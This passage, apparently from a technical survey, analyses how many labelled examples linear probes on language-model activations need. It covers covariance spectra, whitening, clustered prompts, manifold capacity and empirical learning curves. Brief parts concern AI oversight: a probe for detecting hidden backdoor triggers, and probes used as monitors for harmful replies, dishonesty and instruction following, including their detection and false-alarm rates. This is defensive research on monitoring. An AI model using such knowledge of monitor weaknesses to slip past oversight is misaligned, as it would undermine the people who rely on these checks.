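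Three quarters of tr(Σ²) comes from the first principal component, where neither concept has any signal. Because one direction contributes so much of the noise, a probe's accuracy depends heavily on chance. With 23,000 examples, the probe for the second concept might be anywhere from about 80% to 96% accurate, depending on its error along that component.

The table shows how the usual transformations of activations change these numbers when the researcher knows the covariance, for instance from a very large set of unlabelled activations.

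| Method | d_eff, 10th component | Examples for 90% | d_eff, 100th component | Examples for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 424 | 74 | 134,000 | 23,000 |
| Whitening | 4,096 | 710 | 4,096 | 710 |
| Ridge, λ = 0.0032 | 95 | 16 | 340 | 59 |
| Top 50 components, whitened | 50 | 9 | concept lost | none suffices |
| Top 200 components, whitened | 200 | 35 | 200 | 35 |
| All but the top 50 components | concept lost | none suffices | 186 | 32 |

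Whitening multiplies each activation by Σ^(−1/2), which gives every direction a variance of 1. The effective dimension is then d for every concept, so the load n/d determines accuracy again. Accuracy rises greatly for the concept in the low-variance direction. It falls for the concept in the high-variance direction, because whitening amplifies thousands of low-variance directions that contributed almost no noise before.

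Minsker and colleagues prove a general version of this trade-off. When d is at least n, whitening can be worse than a plain difference of means, even if the true covariance is known. The worst case is a concept along the noisiest direction. When n is much larger than d and the signal is strong, whitening does at least as well for every concept, up to constants in the bounds.

Ridge regularisation falls between the two. With a known covariance, it multiplies the mean difference by (Σ + λI)⁻¹, and the effective dimension for a concept along one principal component becomes

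((σ² + λ)/σ²)² × Σⱼ (vⱼ/(vⱼ + λ))².

This equals d when λ is 0 and approaches tr(Σ²)/σ⁴ when λ is very large. At λ = 0.0032, the variance of the 100th component, ridge damps the noisiest directions much as whitening does, but it doesn't amplify the thousands of directions with a variance far below λ. For both concepts, this value of λ works better than either extreme. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) uses the same family of directions and notes that they come from a standard method, regularised discriminant analysis.

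Projecting onto the leading components doesn't by itself help a difference-of-means probe, because nearly all the noise is in the components that the projection keeps. It helps when combined with whitening, because the effective dimension is then the number of components kept. However, the projection may discard a concept that lies outside the leading components, and removing the leading components may discard one that lies within them.

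The spectrum also changes the margin a probe can achieve on random labels. The shortest weight vector that gives n random labels scores of exactly +1 or −1 has a margin of about √κ, where κ solves Σⱼ vⱼ/(vⱼ + κ) = n. With 500 examples, this margin is 2.7 standard deviations if the variances are equal, but only 1.1 times the root-mean-square standard deviation with the power-law spectrum. Comparing a real probe's margin with the equal-variance figure would therefore set too high a threshold for beating random labels.

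### Estimating the covariance

Whitening is much less useful when the covariance has to be estimated from the labelled examples. The refined difference-of-means probe is then linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which multiplies by the inverse of the estimated within-class covariance. It matches unpenalised least squares when n is above d. An invertible linear map of the activations doesn't change LDA's predictions, so the least-squares formula from the previous section applies for any covariance spectrum. Each of the two concepts would need about 7,700 examples for 90% accuracy.

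The covariance matrices in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) have 2.4 to 4.7 million free parameters. The paper trained its main LDA probes on 643,000 to 1.22 million examples, far more than most probing studies have. Lee and colleagues had argued that nonlinear probes sometimes seem better than linear ones only because the linear probe used a poor covariance estimate, so the paper also tested how LDA depends on shrinkage, which pulls the estimated covariance towards a simpler one.

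This drawback can be worth accepting because a mean difference can point mostly in a noisy direction. Suppose the noise has variance 1 in one direction and 0.01 in another, and η is 1 in the first and 0.2 in the second. With unlimited data, a difference-of-means probe gets 85% accuracy because it relies almost entirely on the first direction. LDA gets 98.7% because the second direction has twice as much signal relative to the noise. The cosine between the two probes is 0.24.

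*High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) proves that the two directions coincide only if the mean difference is an eigenvector of the within-class covariance, as in the two-concept example. Whitening makes every direction an eigenvector, and *Which Tasks Survive Self-Supervised Learning?* (2026) shows that the ideal least-squares probe then also points along the mean difference.

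In real activations, the difference of means and its covariance-adjusted version can point in very different directions. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), which studies how models handle conflicting instructions, compared these two probe directions at the last token of the prompt. Their absolute cosine averaged 0.022 across layers. Two random directions in the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models it probed, would average 0.012. Errors in the estimated covariance could account for part of the difference between the probe directions, but the probes separated the classes well.

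The logistic regression direction had an average cosine of 0.30 with the covariance-adjusted direction and 0.07 with the plain difference of means. This order is expected because, as *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* explains, logistic regression converges to the covariance-adjusted direction given enough data from Gaussian classes with a shared covariance.

### The spectra of real activations

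Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the first principal component held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in middle-layer activations across ten language models. The cause is massive activations, which are enormous values in a few dimensions at a few token positions, often the first token of the text. The table gives the first component's share for five of the models, each measured on about 10,000 tokens.

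| Model | All tokens | Without the first position | Also without special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 97% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 96% | 92% | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 77% | 67% | 15% |

These models all date from 2024 or earlier, but Delisle and Tan found a similar pattern in the newer Qwen3 8B. Using up to 100,000 tokens per layer, they found that the first component accounted for 99.7% of the variance at layer 7. Dropping the 0.8% of tokens with the largest activations reduced this to 2.9%.

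The share also varies by layer. In Pythia 160M, measured on 65,705 tokens, it rose from 5% at the embedding to 93% in the middle layers, then fell to 6% after the final normalisation.

Most probes don't face the variance that comes from a few unusual tokens, such as the first token of a text. A probe that reads only the last token usually avoids the first one, but a probe that averages over all tokens includes it with a weight that depends on the text's length, so it makes sense to leave the first token out of the average.

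Even when the dominant direction has a small share of the variance, it can greatly increase the effective dimension of a concept in the other directions. Suppose one direction has 2.9% of the variance, as in Llama 3.1 8B without the first position, and the other 4,095 share the rest equally. The effective dimension of a concept in those other directions is then about 18,500, more than four times the width of the model. Removing the dominant direction reduces it to 4,095.

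Other measurements show large differences between models. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) sampled 10,000 tokens in each of ten languages and counted the principal components needed for 98% of the variance. At the layers examined, the count was 2 for Qwen3 8B and 3,477 for OPT 6.7B, although both models have 4,096 dimensions. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that some models, such as Qwen2.5 1.5B, have large activations in their middle layers, where one or two components were enough for 50% to 90% of the variance. Llama 3 8B needed hundreds at every depth, which fits Delisle and Tan's result for Llama 3.1 8B with the first token excluded.

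Leaving out a few tokens doesn't remove every dominant direction. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) describes outlier dimensions in the last layer of many models. These dimensions take extreme values for most inputs and help the model predict common words.

Real concepts can lie in low-variance directions. Holmström and colleagues trained probes to identify which of ten languages a text was in. Across a wide band of layers in Qwen3 8B, a probe restricted to the leading components, which held 98% of the variance, performed at chance, while a probe restricted to the remaining directions was 96% to 99% accurate. A researcher who kept only the leading components, as is common, would have concluded that those layers don't encode language.

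A single measure of a spectrum's unevenness can't show this. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) shows that IsoScore\*, a popular measure, depends on the eigenvalues only through (Σⱼ vⱼ)²/Σⱼ vⱼ², and not on their directions. For a concept in a random direction, the effective dimension is d² divided by this ratio, and it is never below d. A researcher also needs σ² if the concept's direction is known.

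The formulas also require the covariance within each class, but most published spectra pool all the data. Estimating it takes many examples per class. When *From Geometry to Generalization* (2026) grouped activations by the next token, only 218 tokens in OLMoE and 211 in Qwen3 30B had enough examples for a reliable estimate. Small samples distort the smallest eigenvalues most. If all 4,096 true variances were equal, the smallest eigenvalue estimated from 10,000 activations would be only about 13% of its true value, and whitening would amplify that direction too much.

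### When a perfect fit predicts well

More regularisation gave better predictions for classes with equal variances. Wang and Thrampoulidis show that this still holds when the spectrum is balanced, meaning that the number of examples times the largest eigenvalue is less than the sum of the other eigenvalues. In Llama 3.1 8B, excluding the first position, the spectrum stops being balanced at about 34 examples, even though the first component has only 2.9% of the variance.

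With one dominant direction, a probe that fits every training label exactly can beat a regularised one, provided that the concept lies elsewhere. The reason is that the shortest least-squares solution suppresses the dominant direction automatically. Compared with a difference-of-means probe, it multiplies the component along that direction by about

T/(T + n·v₁),

where v₁ is the largest eigenvalue and T is the sum of the others. A ridge penalty τ on the summed squared errors adds τ to both T terms, so a very large penalty brings the factor back to 1 and restores the noise.

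In one of Wang and Thrampoulidis's simulations, n was 30 and v₁ was ten times T, which makes the factor about 1/300. With 500 dimensions, the error was lowest with no penalty and rose steadily as the penalty increased. With 75 or 100 dimensions, some penalty still reduced the error, because the remaining directions were too few for the noise in them to average out.

Minsker and colleagues extended the analysis to several large eigenvalues and compared four classifiers in simulations with 30 examples, 500 dimensions and a signal in a random direction. When the variances fell gradually from 1 to 0.002, all four did about equally well. When three directions had variance 1 and the other 497 had variance 0.01, the unpenalised classifier did best and the difference of means did poorly. The results differ because the effective dimension is about 670 in the first case and 12,000 in the second.

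Benign overfitting is when a classifier fits noisy training data perfectly and still predicts almost as well as possible. Wang and Thrampoulidis proved that it can occur even when a fixed share of the training labels are wrong. Their result covers equal variances and far more dimensions than examples. If new labels contain the same share of mistakes, the classifier's error on them approaches that share as long as s⁴ grows faster than d/n, or equivalently, there are many more than d/s⁴ examples. Fitting every label is therefore harmless only when the signal is strong enough for the probe to work anyway.

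Some of these results also cover the max-margin probe, and therefore logistic regression without a penalty. If the spectrum is flat enough, every training point lies exactly on the margin, and the max-margin probe equals the shortest least-squares solution. Minsker and colleagues proved that this happens when the signal isn't too strong and tr(Σ)/v₁ exceeds a multiple of n log n. One dominant direction violates that condition, so the advantage of fitting the training data perfectly in such spectra is better established for least squares. In the simulations with one dominant direction, Wang and Thrampoulidis found that unpenalised least squares also beat the max-margin probe when the number of dimensions was large.

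The advantage depends on which directions carry the concept. Minsker and colleagues' guarantee holds only if at most a fifth of the signal's squared length lies in the dominant directions. An unpenalised probe suppresses directions that vary a lot, whether the variation comes from noise or from the concept.

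## Activations that are clustered, repeated or sparse

The calculations so far treat every labelled example as an independent draw, but examples in probing data are often not independent. A researcher may label a few hundred prompts and train on every token in them, or write one template and fill in its blanks a thousand times. Such a training set can have far more rows than independent labels for the probe to fit.

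### Ten thousand tokens from 200 prompts

Suppose a researcher labels 200 prompts, takes the activations of 50 tokens from each, and gives every token its prompt's label. With d = 4,096, the load is 10,000/4,096, or about 2.44. By Cover's formula, the chance that a hyperplane separates 10,000 points with independent random labels at this load is below 10⁻⁷⁰, so a perfect fit looks like strong evidence that the activations encode the concept.

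If the labels were random, however, they would come from only 200 coin tosses, one per prompt, so a probe would never have to give different labels to tokens from the same prompt. *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) adds this restriction to Cover's count by including only the labellings that give all k points of a group the same label. Measured in prompts, the load is 200/4,096, or about 0.05.

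How easily a hyperplane can fit the 200 random labels depends on how similar the tokens within each prompt are. If they were identical, there would be only 200 distinct points, and some hyperplane would fit any labels. If they were no more alike than tokens from different prompts, grouping them would not help, and separation would fail at about 2d tokens as usual. For groups of M such tokens, the limit is 2/M groups per dimension, which *On the Geometry of Generalization and Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues, 2021) uses as a lower bound. With M = 50 and d = 4,096, the limit is about 164 prompts.

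Real activations lie between these extremes. Let ω be the share of the noise variance that all tokens of a prompt have in common, and suppose it is the same in every dimension. A difference-of-means probe averages the common part over 200 prompts and the rest over 10,000 tokens. Its error is therefore the same as with

n/(1 + (M − 1)ω)

independent examples, where n is the number of tokens. The table shows the results for 50 tokens per prompt and d = 4,096. The limits for random labels follow from a theory that Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky (2017), in *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds*, developed for clouds of points.

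| Noise shared within a prompt, ω | Randomly labelled prompts a hyperplane can separate | Independent examples equivalent to 200 prompts | Accuracy on new prompts, s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 164 | 10,000 | 97% |
| 2% | 210 | 5,050 | 97% |
| 10% | 350 | 1,700 | 94% |
| 50% | 1,050 | 390 | 85% |
| 100% | 8,192 | 200 | 79% |

The limit exceeds 200 prompts once ω reaches about 1.6%. Tokens in the same prompt share a topic, language and format, so ω is very probably higher than that in real activations. A probe that fit all 10,000 tokens perfectly would then provide no evidence for the concept.

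Extra tokens add information, but with diminishing returns. At ω = 10%, taking 50 tokens instead of one from each of 200 prompts raises accuracy from 79% to 94%. However many tokens the researcher takes, 200 prompts can't provide more information than 200/ω independent examples, or 2,000 here. Both accuracies are for new prompts, because held-out tokens from the training prompts would contain the shared noise that the probe has already fitted.

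Averaging the 50 activations from each prompt into one vector gives exactly the same difference-of-means direction as training on all 10,000 activations. But the load is 2.44 if we count activations and 0.05 if we count prompts. The number of prompts is the safer basis for judging a perfect fit, because all activations from the same prompt share a label.

### Manifold capacity

A dog seen from many angles produces a cloud of responses in a population of neurons, and a downstream readout has to label all of them "dog". Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky asked how many such clouds a hyperplane can separate when each cloud gets one random label. The critical number of clouds per dimension, called the manifold capacity, extends Gardner's capacity, in which every cloud is a single point.

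If the clouds are tiny, the capacity is 2, as for points. At the other extreme, suppose each cloud is so large that it fills a flat D-dimensional surface. The weight vector must then be perpendicular to every direction within every surface, or some points would end up on the wrong side. For P clouds this uses up PD dimensions and leaves d − PD, in which Cover's threshold applies to the P remaining points. Solving P = 2(d − PD) gives a capacity of

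P/d = 1/(D + ½).

Clouds with D = 10 therefore have a capacity between about 0.1 and 2.

For sizes in between, the theory summarises each cloud by a radius and a dimension. The weight vector of a max-margin classifier is a weighted sum of anchor points, one from each cloud. An anchor point is either a single point in the cloud or an average of several, and it moves when the other clouds move. The cloud radius R is the root-mean-square distance of the anchor point from the cloud's centre, divided by the centre's distance from the origin. The cloud dimension D measures how many directions the anchor points spread over. For a round ball, R and D are close to the ordinary radius and dimension unless the ball is large, but other shapes can have a cloud dimension much smaller than their ordinary dimension. For example, one shape with 200 corners in 100 dimensions has a cloud dimension of only about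 9 when it is small.

When D is about 5 or more, the capacity is approximately Gardner's capacity α_c(m) at a margin of

m = R√D/√(1 + R²).

The centre of each cloud needs a margin because other points in the cloud lie closer to the hyperplane and must also be on the correct side. For D = 10, the capacity is about 1.2 clouds per dimension at R = 0.1 and about 0.17 at R = 1. With 4,096 dimensions, that is about 5,100 and 680 clouds respectively.

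Large clouds also cancel most of the effect of rare labels on the separability threshold. For single points, the threshold rises steeply as one class becomes rarer. Chung and colleagues found that this holds for clouds only while the share of positive clouds times R² is well below 1. If 1% of prompts are positive and each prompt forms a cloud with R = 20, that product is 4, and the imbalance does little to help a hyperplane fit random labels.

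### Capacity measured in language models

Researchers usually apply the theory to clouds that each represent a category, such as nouns. A high capacity means the categories are easy to tell apart. A model has far more dimensions than there are categories to test, so researchers measure capacity directly by reducing the number of dimensions until a hyperplane can separate only half of the random labellings of the categories. The theory predicts this number of dimensions from the clouds' geometry.

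*Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations* (2020) measured capacity in BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT, DistilBERT and the first GPT, all with 768 dimensions. It grouped activations into clouds by word, part of speech, semantic category, type of named entity or depth in the sentence's grammatical tree, with 50 examples in each cloud. When BERT had to guess a hidden word, capacity rose from layer to layer for all these groupings except tree depth, as the clouds became smaller, lower-dimensional and less correlated. When the word was visible, capacity started much higher and fell through the layers, most steeply for words, because the activations for each occurrence took on more of its context. So whether a category becomes easier to probe in later layers can depend on whether the probed token already reveals it.

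Prompts also change the clouds. In *The Geometry of Prompting*, Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues (2025) used sentences labelled for sentiment, topic and intent, with five categories of each. They gave a model each sentence in three ways: alone, with an instruction to classify it, and after worked examples. The examples raised the capacity of the sentence's own tokens in early and middle layers, while the instruction did not. At the last token, both raised capacity, but the examples raised it more, even when there were too few for the model to answer as accurately as it did with the instruction.

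With five worked examples, the model's accuracy ranged from below 10% to about 60% depending on the choice of examples. Capacity at the last token barely changed, so the sentiment categories were about equally separable in good and bad runs. Kirsanov and colleagues attribute most of the difference in accuracy to how the model's output layer decoded them. A linear probe could do well on activations from a run in which the model answers badly. The number of labels the probe needs may also depend on the text before the sentence being classified, so a learning curve measured with one prompt format may not hold for another.

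### Repeated templates

Templates reduce the number of dimensions the activations span as well as the number of independent labels. For example, the template "The city of X is in Y" gives 1,000 sentences with 50 cities and 20 countries. If the activation at the last token is the sum of a city vector and a country vector, the 1,000 activations span at most 69 dimensions, so random labels, one per sentence, stop being separable by about 138 sentences. But if each city gets a random label shared by its 20 sentences, a hyperplane can always fit all 1,000, because there are only 50 independent labels and the city vectors can be linearly independent.

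Sums of this kind are not in general position even within their 69 dimensions. The activations for "Paris, France" and "Rome, Italy" add up to the same vector as those for "Paris, Italy" and "Rome, France". Any linear probe gives the two pairs the same total score, so it can't mark the first pair true and the second pair false. A probe that separates them has found something in the activations beyond a sum of city and country, even though four examples are very few for 4,096 dimensions. It need not have found truth, because any small departure from an exact sum can make the four points independent, and a probe with large enough weights can then fit any labels.

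Häberle and Bölcskei extend Cover's theorem to such data in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026). They prove that the number of separable labellings of n points is at least C(n,k) and at most C(n,r). Here r is the number of dimensions the points span, and k is the largest number for which every set of k points is linearly independent. The bounds are equal when k equals r, but they are far apart in the city example, where r is 69 and k is 3.

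They also treat data made up of several components, such as flat or curved surfaces, with points in general position within each one. The separation capacity is then twice the number of dimensions spanned by the smallest component. The capacity is this low because it must hold for almost every set of points, including sets that come entirely from that component. A training set spread over several templates can remain separable with many more points than this capacity, so the result is most useful as a warning about data from a single template.

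### Sparse features that share dimensions

Sparse data are a special case of this theory. If every point in a plane lies on one of the two axes, lines through the origin can produce only four labellings, however many points there are, because choosing a sign for each axis fixes every label. More generally, if each activation combines only a few feature directions, the number of possible labellings depends on which features the examples use. Häberle and Bölcskei prove that adding unused dimensions doesn't change this number.

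According to the superposition hypothesis, a language model can store many more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and keeping the directions nearly perpendicular, which works if only a few features are active at once. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) proves bounds on the number of dimensions needed for a linear readout to recover every feature. For m features with at most k active, a number of dimensions proportional to k² log m is enough, and at least on the order of (k²/log k)·log(m/k) are necessary. If the readout may be nonlinear, k log(m/k) dimensions are enough, up to a constant factor, as implied by 2006 results in compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse signals from few measurements.

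The number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, but a linear readout needs about four times as many dimensions when twice as many features are active at once. A model could hold information that a nonlinear method can recover but no linear probe can, however many labels are available.

The k² comes from interference between features. If a probe measures a feature by projecting the activation onto that feature's direction, every other active feature adds its cosine with that direction. Among a million random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the largest such cosine is about 0.08. If 100 features with cosines near that size were active together, they would add about 8 to a signal of size 1. To prevent this for every combination of k active features, the largest cosine must be well below 1/k, which requires d to grow as k² log m.

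Typical inputs are much easier than the worst case, because most cosines are smaller and their signs vary. With 100 random features active, the interference has a standard deviation of about √(100/4,096), or 0.16. A cutoff halfway between a feature's two values, 0 and 1, is about 3.2 standard deviations from each, so the probe is right about 99.9% of the time. The bounds of Garg and colleagues therefore limit readouts that must never fail, while a probe that only needs good average accuracy can work with fewer dimensions.

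Interference also determines how many labelled examples a probe needs. Many random features of size 1, with k active at a time, produce a noise variance of about k/d in every dimension. The concept shifts the activation by 1, so each class mean is ½ from the midpoint, and the signal strength is s = ½√(d/k). Substituting this into the earlier rule that useful prediction begins at about d/s⁴ examples gives

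n ≈ 16k²/d.

With d = 4,096, this comes to about 40 labeled examples when 100 features are active and about 600 when 400 are. A wider model needs fewer because the same interference spreads over more dimensions. Real features differ in size and often occur together, so these figures show how the number scales but don't predict it for a particular model.

### Where Gaussian predictions fail for real labels

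Interference from many weak features is close to Gaussian because it is a sum of many small terms. A few strong features instead divide the activations into clusters. Gerace and colleagues showed that this clustering often makes no difference to the training loss when the labels are random. It can make a large difference when the labels are real.

Mai and Liao (2024), in *The Breakdown of Gaussian Universality in Classification of High-dimensional Linear Factor Mixtures*, modeled each activation as a sum of many independent factors, a few of which carry the label. They found that training and held-out accuracy match those for Gaussian classes with the same means and covariances if and only if the noise in the label-carrying factors is Gaussian. The other factors can have almost any distribution, because their contributions to the classifier's score average out.

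The Gaussian prediction can be far off, as one of their simulations shows. The class means lie at ±√2 along one direction, and the noise in that direction is always exactly +1 or −1. The positive class therefore lies at 0.41 and 2.41 and the negative class at −0.41 and −2.41, so a classifier can separate them perfectly. Gaussian classes with the same mean and variance would allow at most 92% accuracy. Their separability threshold would be about 6.7 examples per dimension, whereas the simulated classes remain separable however many examples there are.

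The failure matters little when there are few labels. *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization* (Yaakoubi, Louart and colleagues, 2026) explains why, though its argument rests partly on an unproved extension of a Gaussian theorem. A new example's score is approximately the score the average probe would give it, which may be far from Gaussian, plus independent Gaussian noise from the error in the probe's direction. This noise dominates when there are few training examples. The table applies this result to a difference-of-means probe on the classes just described, placed in 4,096 dimensions.

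| Training examples | Load α | Actual accuracy | Gaussian prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.05 | 66% | 66% |
| 1,000 | 0.24 | 78% | 79% |
| 10,000 | 2.4 | 91% | 90% |
| 50,000 | 12 | 99% | 92% |

The two agree to within about a percentage point at the loads where most probes operate. The Gaussian formula fails mainly in predicting the probe's eventual accuracy. If it were fitted to the first two rows, it would predict that accuracy levels off at about 92%.

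Non-Gaussian signals also affect the choice of loss. Mai and Liao prove that least squares uses only means and covariances. It therefore can't exploit a gap between clusters, and can lose the advantage it has when clusters are Gaussian and inseparable. In a simulation with 800 examples in 200 dimensions and the best penalty for each loss, logistic regression beat least squares when one of the two label-carrying factors had two-valued noise, but not when both had Gaussian noise.

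Clusters cause a related problem when the concept is more common in some than in others. *Are Gaussian data all you need?* (Pesce, Krzakala and colleagues, 2023) studies data that form several Gaussian clusters, with labels that depend on a separate direction. If that direction is unrelated to the cluster means and the clusters have the same covariance, modelling the data as a single Gaussian gives the correct errors, and the separability threshold is unchanged. Even a small correlation between the direction and the cluster means makes this result fail. Such correlations are probably the norm in probing data, since harmful requests, for example, are more common in some topics than in others.

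A researcher can often fix the prediction by using several Gaussian clusters instead of one. *Universality laws for Gaussian mixtures in generalized linear models* (2023) reports that mixtures describe many learning problems correctly, including some with images produced by a neural network. Mai and Liao note that this result assumes nearly Gaussian scores within each class, which nobody can check from the data distribution alone. After training a probe, though, a researcher can plot its held-out scores separately for each class. Two humps within one class would suggest that the accuracy formula needs more clusters.

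## How many labelled examples probes have needed in practice

Reports that probes need very few labelled examples go back at least to 2024. MacDiarmid and colleagues built their hidden-trigger probe from a single pair of contrasting answers. Checkervarty also cites Liu and colleagues, whose truthfulness probes were as accurate with 10 examples per dataset as with 800. Liu's team trained on several datasets together, so they used more than 10 examples in total, and adding datasets kept improving the probe. Later studies plotted learning curves for probes trained on sets of many sizes. Most of these curves lie at loads below 0.3.

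### Three monitoring concepts

Checkervarty compared probes for three concepts: whether a situation is high-stakes, whether a reply could harm a person, and whether a reply follows the user's instruction. The tests used 6,462 conversations from 14 collections, with equal numbers of positives and negatives. Four language models wrote the training conversations, using either a basic prompt that defined the concept and gave an example, or a detailed prompt that also described the kinds of conversation in the tests. The main probes used activations from layer 32 of Gemma 3 27B, which have 5,376 dimensions. This table gives the AUROC with the detailed prompt, averaged over the four models that wrote the training conversations.

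| n | Load α | High stakes | Harmful replies | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| 30 | 0.006 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| 80 | 0.015 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| 170 | 0.03 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| 350 | 0.07 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| 590 | 0.11 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.84 |

Checkervarty counted a curve as saturated once no further doubling of the training set raised AUROC by more than 0.01. The high-stakes curves saturated at 110 to 170 examples and the harmful-reply curves at 110 to 350. No instruction-following curve saturated before 350, and two of the four were still rising at 590.

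Instruction following also needed the most examples on two mid-sized models, Qwen3 8B and Mistral NeMo 12B. On the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, the probes barely learned it, gaining 0.06 in AUROC between 10 and 590 examples. Llama has 2,048 dimensions, so 590 examples give a load of 0.29, well above Gemma's 0.11. Llama's probes should therefore have learned fastest if the load decided the outcome.

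More examples sometimes made a probe worse. With the short prompt and Llama 3.3 70B as the generator, the AUROC for instruction following fell from 0.78 at 80 examples to 0.71 at 590. The larger sets probably made the probe rely on peculiarities of the generated text. Double descent is an unlikely cause at such low loads.

The sizes in the table exclude the labels used to decide when to stop training. Training stopped when the probe did best on a separate set of real conversations, which had 1,908 labels for high stakes, 290 for harmful replies and 404 for instruction following. Choosing when to stop is much like choosing the strength of a regularization penalty, so these labels helped far less than they would have as training data, but someone with only ten labels in total could not repeat the procedure.

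When Checkervarty trained on the real conversations instead, the instruction-following probe reached an AUROC of 0.79 with 80 examples and 0.97 with 300. The high-stakes probe reached 0.90 with 80 examples and 0.96 with 590. Gemma's activations therefore encode instruction following well, although a probe needs more than 80 examples to detect it this accurately.

A loss of a few hundredths of AUROC can matter a lot for a monitor. If both classes have Gaussian scores with equal variance, a probe with an AUROC of 0.96 catches about 57% of positives when it flags 1% of negatives, while a probe at 0.90 catches about 31%. The balanced test sets also don't show how many false alarms a probe would raise when positives are rare. With one positive per thousand conversations, the 0.96 probe would raise about 18 false alarms for every correct one at the same threshold.

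### Examples of the right kind

To compare the curves, Checkervarty fitted each one with

A(n) = L + (U − L)/(1 + (n/m)^(−k)),

where A(n) is the AUROC with n examples, L is the starting level, U is the level the curve approaches, and k sets its steepness. The half-gain size, m, is the number of examples at which the probe has made half of its total gain. Its median was 22 for high stakes, 22 for harmful replies and 164 for instruction following. Estimates for single curves are rough, and for a third of them the 95% interval for m spans more than a factor of ten.

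Across 383 curves, differences between the test collections explained 42–45% of the variance in log m. The generator, the probed model and the prompt together explained less than 10%.

Instruction following needed more training data than the other two concepts mostly because of differences between kinds of conversation. Each test collection contains one kind, such as unjustified refusals or answers that contradict a supplied document. When the training examples were all of the same kind as those in the test collection, the median half-gain size was 11 for instruction following and 7 for both harmful replies and high stakes. With real conversations, it was 17 for instruction following, 9 for harmful replies and 12 for high stakes.

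Mixing all the kinds raised the half-gain size about fivefold for instruction following, twofold for harmful replies and hardly at all for high stakes. An example of an unjustified refusal does little to help a probe detect contradicted documents, so much of a mixed instruction-following set is of little use for any one test. On a log scale, the effect of mixing accounts for 79% of the gap in half-gain size between instruction following and the other two concepts with synthetic data, and 66% with real data.

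A researcher can estimate the multiplier before collecting a full training set. If T is the AUROC of a probe trained on one kind and tested on the others, and there are K kinds, Checkervarty proposes

R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T),

where R is the half-gain size of the mixed set divided by that of a single kind. Perfect transfer gives R = 1, and transfer at chance gives R = K. The rule came within a factor of two of the measured value for 12 of 14 collections with real data and 8 of 13 with synthetic data.

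### Fewer dimensions from a sparse autoencoder

If the number of dimensions were the main obstacle, reducing it should help most when labels are scarce. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested one way of reducing it on 113 yes-or-no tasks, from judging grammar to recognising front-page headlines, with 20 training-set sizes from 2 to 1,024 examples. The main probes used last-token activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, which have 3,584 dimensions, so the load (examples per dimension) ran from 0.0006 to 0.29.

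A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The dictionaries here had between 16,000 and a million entries. For each task, Kantamneni and colleagues kept the 16 or 128 features whose averages differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic probe on only those. With 128 examples, the load (examples per input dimension) is 0.04 for the full 3,584 dimensions, 1 for 128 features and 8 for 16 features.

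The next experiment tested whether adding sparse-autoencoder probes would help a researcher who always picks the method with the best validation score. The other methods were logistic regression on the activations, logistic regression on principal components, and three nonlinear methods. Averaged over the tasks, adding the sparse-autoencoder probes gave no meaningful improvement at any training size, and it didn't help when positives made up anywhere from 5% to 95% of the data. With full-size training sets, logistic regression on the activations was most often the best method.

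A 16-feature probe can fit noise more easily than its nominal load implies, because the labels also determine which features it keeps. With ten examples and 16,000 candidate features, many will differ between the classes by chance. Sparse autoencoders also reconstruct activations imperfectly, so their features may omit information that an ordinary probe can use.

Here n includes the labels used for validation, unlike in Checkervarty's curves. Kantamneni and colleagues set aside a fifth of the labels when n was above 128 and used cross-validation for smaller sets. With three or fewer examples, they chose the penalty by its score on the training data. At the smallest sizes, several methods often had perfect validation scores, so validation could not distinguish between them.

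They also flipped up to half of the training labels at random and found that logistic regression did better on average than a probe on 128 features. The difference-of-means formula shows how costly wrong labels are. If a share p is wrong, the signal in the mean difference shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2p while the noise stays nearly the same. The n noisy labels are then worth about

n(1 − 2p)²

correct ones. With 10% of labels wrong, 1,000 examples are worth 640, and with 25% wrong they are worth 250. Such error rates occur in practice. For 1,000 sentences from CoLA, a standard grammar dataset, a majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels. The formula assumes random mistakes, however, and a probe can learn systematic ones.

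Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a small advantage for sparse autoencoders on one dataset, using features pooled over all tokens. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried such pooling on 60 tasks, the share on which sparse-autoencoder probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. That share fell to 8.7% when they also let the ordinary probes combine tokens using learned weights.

### Rare positives and harder tasks

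For a rare behaviour, a researcher may have a handful of positive examples and any number of negatives. Adding more negatives helps no more than doubling a balanced training set would, because the equivalent balanced sample never exceeds four times the number of positives.

Tyagi and Heimersheim's measurements fit this pattern. With one to ten positives, using all the available negatives instead of only as many negatives as positives raised the average AUROC of their five best probes by 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the gains were 0.000 and 0.007, because the learning curves were nearly flat.

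They also had a language model write extra spam emails from the real ones. Doubling the number of positives this way raised AUROC by 0.026, about as much as doubling the real ones. Performance got worse with ten or twenty times as many. Some of the generated emails were very similar, and near-copies add little independent information.

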